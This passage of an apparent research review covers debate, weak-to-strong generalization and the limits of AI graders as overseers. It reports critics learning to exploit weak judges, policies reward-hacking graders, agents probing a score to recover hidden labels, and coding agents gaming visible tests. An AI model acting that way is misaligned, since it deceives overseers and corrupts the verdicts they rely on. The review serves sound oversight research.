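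Kenton and colleagues also tested how much training could improve a critic. They kept the solutions fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may rarely have changed its first assessment.

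The task also made judging harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and an answer can be correct even when a step is false. After a critic exposes a bad step, the judge may still have to solve the problem. Debate might work better for proofs, since one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof, but the study didn't include any.

### Critics who exploited the judge

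In 2026, Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic, both Qwen3-30B-A3B, on competition mathematics, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

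The solver could still improve because even a judge this strict can have a positive J. But J could fall to zero with further training, and a developer without gold labels wouldn't notice.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used and tell which solutions were correct. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a critic can win at most 10% of debates by pointing out real errors, and must discredit correct solutions to win more. If the solver is right 70% of the time, that limit rises to 30%. Harder problems therefore give the critic more reason to look for real errors, at least early in training.

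Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to make the problems harder for it, which also left the critic less room to look for errors. Kenton and colleagues allowed unlimited private reasoning and limited only the length of the text that the judge saw. Before they set that limit, their critics had also overwhelmed the judge. Both teams' results suggest that an unrestricted critic will probably learn to exploit a weak judge, but the teams disagree about how far the right problems and limits can prevent this.

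### When a critic has something to add

A critic with no reason to lie can also fail to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics that were free to agree or disagree with a solution, without training any of the models. It compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models, in which the stronger model wrote and criticised the solutions and the weaker one judged them. The main measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong solutions.

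Debate raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. In the three where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The critic classified solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone in all three of these pairings, but in neither of the other two. In all five, the stronger model could check solutions better than it could write them, so that ability alone was not enough for debate to help. With only five pairings, it is plausible but not established that debate helps when the critic is the better classifier.

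The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes a task in which a program had to recognise when no tree with *n* nodes could have a required sum of subtree sizes. The program rejected only sums below *n*, and the judge at first accepted it. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1, so three nodes can't give a sum of 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program. In another task, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* = 0, but that judge, gpt-oss-20b, made up a special case that wasn't in the code and accepted the program. The share of gpt-oss-20b's correct verdicts that showed it doing its own checking fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate, where it had a critique to read.

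In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues updated the post with results on olympiad-style mathematics. The table gives the judges' macro-F1.

| Solver and critic / judge | Solution only | Solution defended by its author | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
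| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate scored higher than consultancy (the second column) in every row, but much of that advantage arose because a one-sided defence made the judges worse. A critique helped only the first pairing, compared with showing the judge the solution alone. Rebuttals added little in any subject, which fits Kenton and colleagues' result with their ordinary judge.

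Even where a critique helped, the judges may have mostly copied the critic's verdict. On the problems for which the researchers report this comparison, Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, so copying may not explain the whole drop. If copying explains most of it, a developer could get nearly the same result by using the critic as the judge. A separate judge is useful mainly when the developer doesn't trust the critic, and the critic in this experiment had no incentive to deceive.

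### What debate could add to a stronger judge

If the judge is stronger than the policy, a critic that uses the policy model will usually be worse than the judge at classifying solutions. Elasky and colleagues' account implies that such a critic should help the judge little. They tested part of this by replacing the judge in one programming experiment with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that wrote the solutions and critiques. The table gives macro-F1 for both judges.

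| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution defended by its author | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The advantage of full debate over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033. With a simpler prompt, the advantage was 0.073 for the smaller judge and 0.019 for the larger one, though the 0.019 could be due to chance. The larger judge did no better with a critique than the smaller judge did. For a single round of judging, a developer who can afford a stronger judge therefore gets most of the benefit without a debate. But a critique helped slightly when judge and critic were the same model, perhaps because the critic's call adds computation for finding faults.

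A critic that is a poor judge overall might help a stronger judge by telling it where to look. In Naik and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b found more errors in olympiad proofs when its prompts directed it to different kinds of fault, so it could recognise errors that it hadn't looked for without that direction. A weak critic could point to some of these errors, provided the judge checks each objection and dismisses the false ones.

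How much critiques help depends on how many wrong solutions the judge accepts without them. The earlier judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 30% of the time, and critiques cut the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions to 10% without affecting its acceptance of correct ones, the share of accepted solutions that are correct would rise from 67% to 80%. For a judge that accepts the same share of correct solutions but only 5% of wrong ones, that figure is already 89%, and halving the 5% to 2.5% would raise it to 94%.

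Training could make the critic more valuable than these figures suggest. Wang found that a fixed judge's false positive rate can rise as the policy changes, even if the judge starts with a large lead. A critic that trains alongside the policy can learn to attack new kinds of wrong solution as they appear. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge started slightly ahead of the policy at solving problems, and the benefit of debate appeared as training went on. By then the policy had overtaken the judge, so the result doesn't show what happens when the judge keeps its lead.

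The critic would also share the solver's weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' method, one model plays both roles, so if it relies on a false lemma as solver, it may well overlook the error as critic. A stronger model could serve as the critic, but it wouldn't learn from the same training, and the fixed critics in their preliminary runs didn't help. None of these experiments compared training with and without a critic under a judge that remained clearly stronger than the policy, so the size of any benefit in that setting is unknown.

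## What a strong grader's failures imply for weak overseers

The failures of strong judges suggest a pessimistic argument about weak overseers. Oversight should be easiest when a strong judge grades a weak policy. Even then, judges accept wrong solutions, and the policy learns during training to produce more of them. On this argument, an overseer in the opposite position can't be trusted to train a model stronger than itself.

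The main evidence against this conclusion comes from research on weak-to-strong supervision, in which strong models trained on a weak model's labels often become more accurate than the weak model.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model to stand in for a human supervising a superhuman model. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels to find out what the student could have achieved. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

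They introduced the performance gap recovered for this experiment, with the teacher's accuracy as the baseline.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student |
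| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without labels: 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence remedy lets the student keep a confident prediction that contradicts the teacher's label. It helped most when the student was far stronger than the teacher, but it slightly hurt smaller students.

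Predicting preferences, the task most like grading, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences, and did not train a policy against the student.

### Why a student may not copy its teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student has already learned most of what it needs, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. The idea fits the finding that larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise them.

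Students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the training data ended. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels. A developer who trains a policy against a judge would also need true labels to find the best point to stop.

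Later theories credit the student's greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or stopping early, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Another line of work, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) extends, links the improvement to how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels:

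student's error ≤ teacher's error − (difference − ε),

where ε is a remainder that has to be small for the bound to be useful. A student that reproduces the labels exactly gains nothing.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors a student inherits in a simple case, a linear model with squared error. The student's error is

*A* + ‖*Pe*‖²,

where *A* is the error the student would have with true labels, *e* is the teacher's error, and *Pe* is the part of it that the student is able to represent. The rest disappears in training. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when the teachers' largest error is one that it can't represent.

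They also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which situation applies. In another example, two situations look identical to anyone without true labels, but training on the same teacher's labels lowers the error in one and raises it in the other. Any method that has to tell them apart without true labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A student may therefore filter out its overseer's mistakes without the overseer being able to find out. The proof covers only linear models, but nothing suggests that the problem is easier for language models.

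### When AI agents searched for better methods

Students can recover much more of the gap than they did in 2023. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 0.5-billion-parameter model taught a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days.

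Unlike a real weak overseer, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the score to work out the true label. However, the best method also worked on two sets of problems that the agents had not used in their search. In one of them, the student was learning to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct.

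The mathematics problems were also a weak test, because the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, and a method could therefore do well without using either the teacher or the student's mathematical knowledge. When the team tried another of the agents' leading methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance. The researchers had asked the model only for one-word choices between responses, and they suspect that this gave them too little information.

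### Graders that mark harder problems than they trained on

An overseer might instead label only problems it can judge reliably, and hope that what the grader learns carries over to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, 2024) tested this on MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained solvers and verifiers on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five.

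The verifiers helped choose among solutions, especially on harder problems. A 34-billion-parameter solver scored 52.5% on 500 test problems when it wrote 1,024 solutions for each and a verifier weighted their votes. With an ordinary vote among 256 solutions, it scored at most 46.0%, though the extra solutions may explain part of the difference. Even a 7-billion-parameter verifier improved the choice among this solver's solutions.

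The results from reinforcement learning are less convincing. In the best run, rewards that included the verifier's scores raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on easy problems from 44.1% to 53.8%. Accuracy on hard problems rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers out of roughly 260. The researchers also chose when to stop each run by testing the policy on problems from all five levels, so they still used true answers to hard problems.

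Other studies disagree about how well training on easy problems prepares models for hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models shown third-grade questions did almost as well on college questions as models shown college questions. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the problems in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them, then divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels. Fine-tuning on one level helped most on neighbouring levels and sometimes made a model worse than before on distant ones.

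The two studies measured difficulty differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Kordi and colleagues found that the problems people consider hard are often not the ones models fail, so a set that looks easy to people may contain problems that are hard for models. They also trained solvers, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that graders may generalise better.

### A strong model in place of a human expert

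Sometimes an expert can judge the work but has time to judge only a little of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, simulated this with a strong model as the expert and a weaker model as both the policy and the routine judge. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

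Training directly on the expert's scores took about 100,000 gradings, and the resulting improvement over the untrained policy is the upper limit. The table gives the share of that improvement achieved by methods that used fewer expert gradings.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans | Expert gradings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% | Few needed, only to decide when to stop |
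| Weak judge with guidance based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% | 30 to 50 times fewer |
| Weak judge repeatedly fine-tuned on the expert's feedback | 80% to 100% | 100% | 3 to 20 times fewer |

Training against the weak judge alone raised the scores the expert gave the policy for at most a few hundred steps and then lowered them. The weak judge's scores agreed reasonably well with the expert's at first, but less so as the policy changed. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's comments about the policy's latest work restored the agreement. A judge fine-tuned only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of each update, so the comments evidently provided information that the scores did not.

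These results are encouraging for an expert who is short of time, but less so for an overseer who can't judge the work, because every successful method depended on fresh verdicts from a better judge. Neither task has an answer key, so any mistakes the two Claude experts make consistently would count as improvements.

### Judges and debaters of different strengths

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker. In their debate game, two models argued opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and a judge chose the winner without seeing the text that the question was about. The researchers gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. These work like chess ratings, so if the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' is *D*, the judge is right with probability

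1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by a public website where people vote for the better of two responses. On three of the four sets of questions, models with higher general ability were better judges but were no harder to judge when they debated. This is partly because a more persuasive model in this game can argue better for the right answer as well as the wrong one.

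The researchers estimate that a judge succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters lead it by 400 points in general ability, compared with 50% for a judge that guesses. With a gap that large, people would prefer the stronger model's response about ten times out of eleven. The models tested were at most 274 points apart, so the estimate assumes that the trend continues. Each set had only 20 questions, and nobody trained the debaters to win.

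### Whether a strong judge over a weak policy is the easiest case

Weaker policies seem easier for a given judge to grade, as Zhou and colleagues found. But the argument also depends on the judge's lead over the policy protecting it from grading errors, and a judge's own ability may matter more than its lead.

Most of the evidence favours that objection. In Wang's paired comparisons, policies exploited the judges with the larger lead sooner and more severely, though the study was too small to separate lead from ability. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the objection with results from medicine. Under a weak grader, the share of undeserved credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of three sizes, while the policy under a strong grader kept improving. Success in Engels and colleagues' debates also depended much more on the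 judge than on the debaters.

Stronger models don't always exploit their graders more. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests programming agents, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although none eliminated it.

If an overseer's ability matters more than its lead over the policy, a weaker overseer isn't automatically disqualified. It still has to be good enough to judge the work, which is harder when the policy's mistakes are subtler. Few of these studies included a judge much weaker than its policy, so they can't show how far the objection extends.

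### Whether better methods could remove the judges' errors

Strong judges certainly accept wrong work, and GPT-5.5's errors on university-level proofs show that this isn't confined to small models.

Yet many of a judge's mistakes happen because it doesn't use an ability it has. Varied prompts helped gpt-oss-120b find errors it had been passing, and Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers once it had to write its own answer first. Better methods could prevent many of strong judges' failures, so those failures are poor evidence about the limits of oversight.

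This objection applies less to weak overseers, because committing to an answer first helps only a judge that can usually solve the problem. Other overseers need a different remedy, such as a reference solution or a critic. Debate did help a judge after the policy had surpassed it, but the gap between them was modest.

### Whether training has to enlarge the errors

Ye and Benton's weak judges failed in the same way as Wang's, on different tasks and with larger policies. But in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against judges that reasoned before grading did improve on competition problems, as measured against answer keys.

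*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy with 4 billion parameters against seven deliberately flawed graders, while an exact grader scored every attempt. Errors that left the ranking of solutions unchanged, including those of a language-model judge, did not harm training. This makes sense for GRPO, which compares each solution only with others in its group.

A grader's errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training amplified a grader's false positives more when they were shared across many problems. The evidence therefore suggests that training can enlarge a grader's errors, mainly when the policy can learn to trigger them. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a new grader has errors of this kind.

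### From strong judges to weak overseers

A weaker overseer might still succeed even if strong judges fail and training makes their failures worse. The student might not inherit the overseer's mistakes, or an independent check might limit them.

Burns and colleagues' experiments support the hope about inheritance when the teacher labels a fixed set of examples. The student can't change which examples the teacher sees, so it can't search for the teacher's mistakes. Reinforcement learning removes this protection because the policy writes each new solution the judge grades. Burns and colleagues listed as an open question whether their students would be robust to this kind of training. Success with fixed labels is therefore weak evidence that a strong policy would not exploit a weak judge's errors.

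They also give two reasons their experiments may be too optimistic. A future model trained on human writing will probably predict human mistakes well, which makes those mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Their students had also trained on a lot of human work at the level they were supposed to reach, whereas a superhuman model would have few examples of superhuman work to learn from.

Independent checks have better support. Lean's kernel cannot find a difficult proof, but it can reliably check one written by a far stronger mathematician or model, provided the formal statement is the intended one. A weaker overseer can therefore sometimes be trusted. Lean's check works because mathematics has exact rules. Most work that people want to delegate to AI has no such rules, so oversight will probably be harder there than in mathematics.

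Without such a check, a weaker judge can still be useful for a while. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy became better than its judge at solving problems before the policy's accuracy began to fall. The evidence shows that weaker overseers can't detect from their own verdicts when they have started to fail, because the reward keeps rising after the policy has stopped improving. It doesn't show that they always fail. Even a few reliable verdicts on the policy's latest work would help, as they did for Ye and Benton, but nobody yet knows how to get them for work beyond every human expert.
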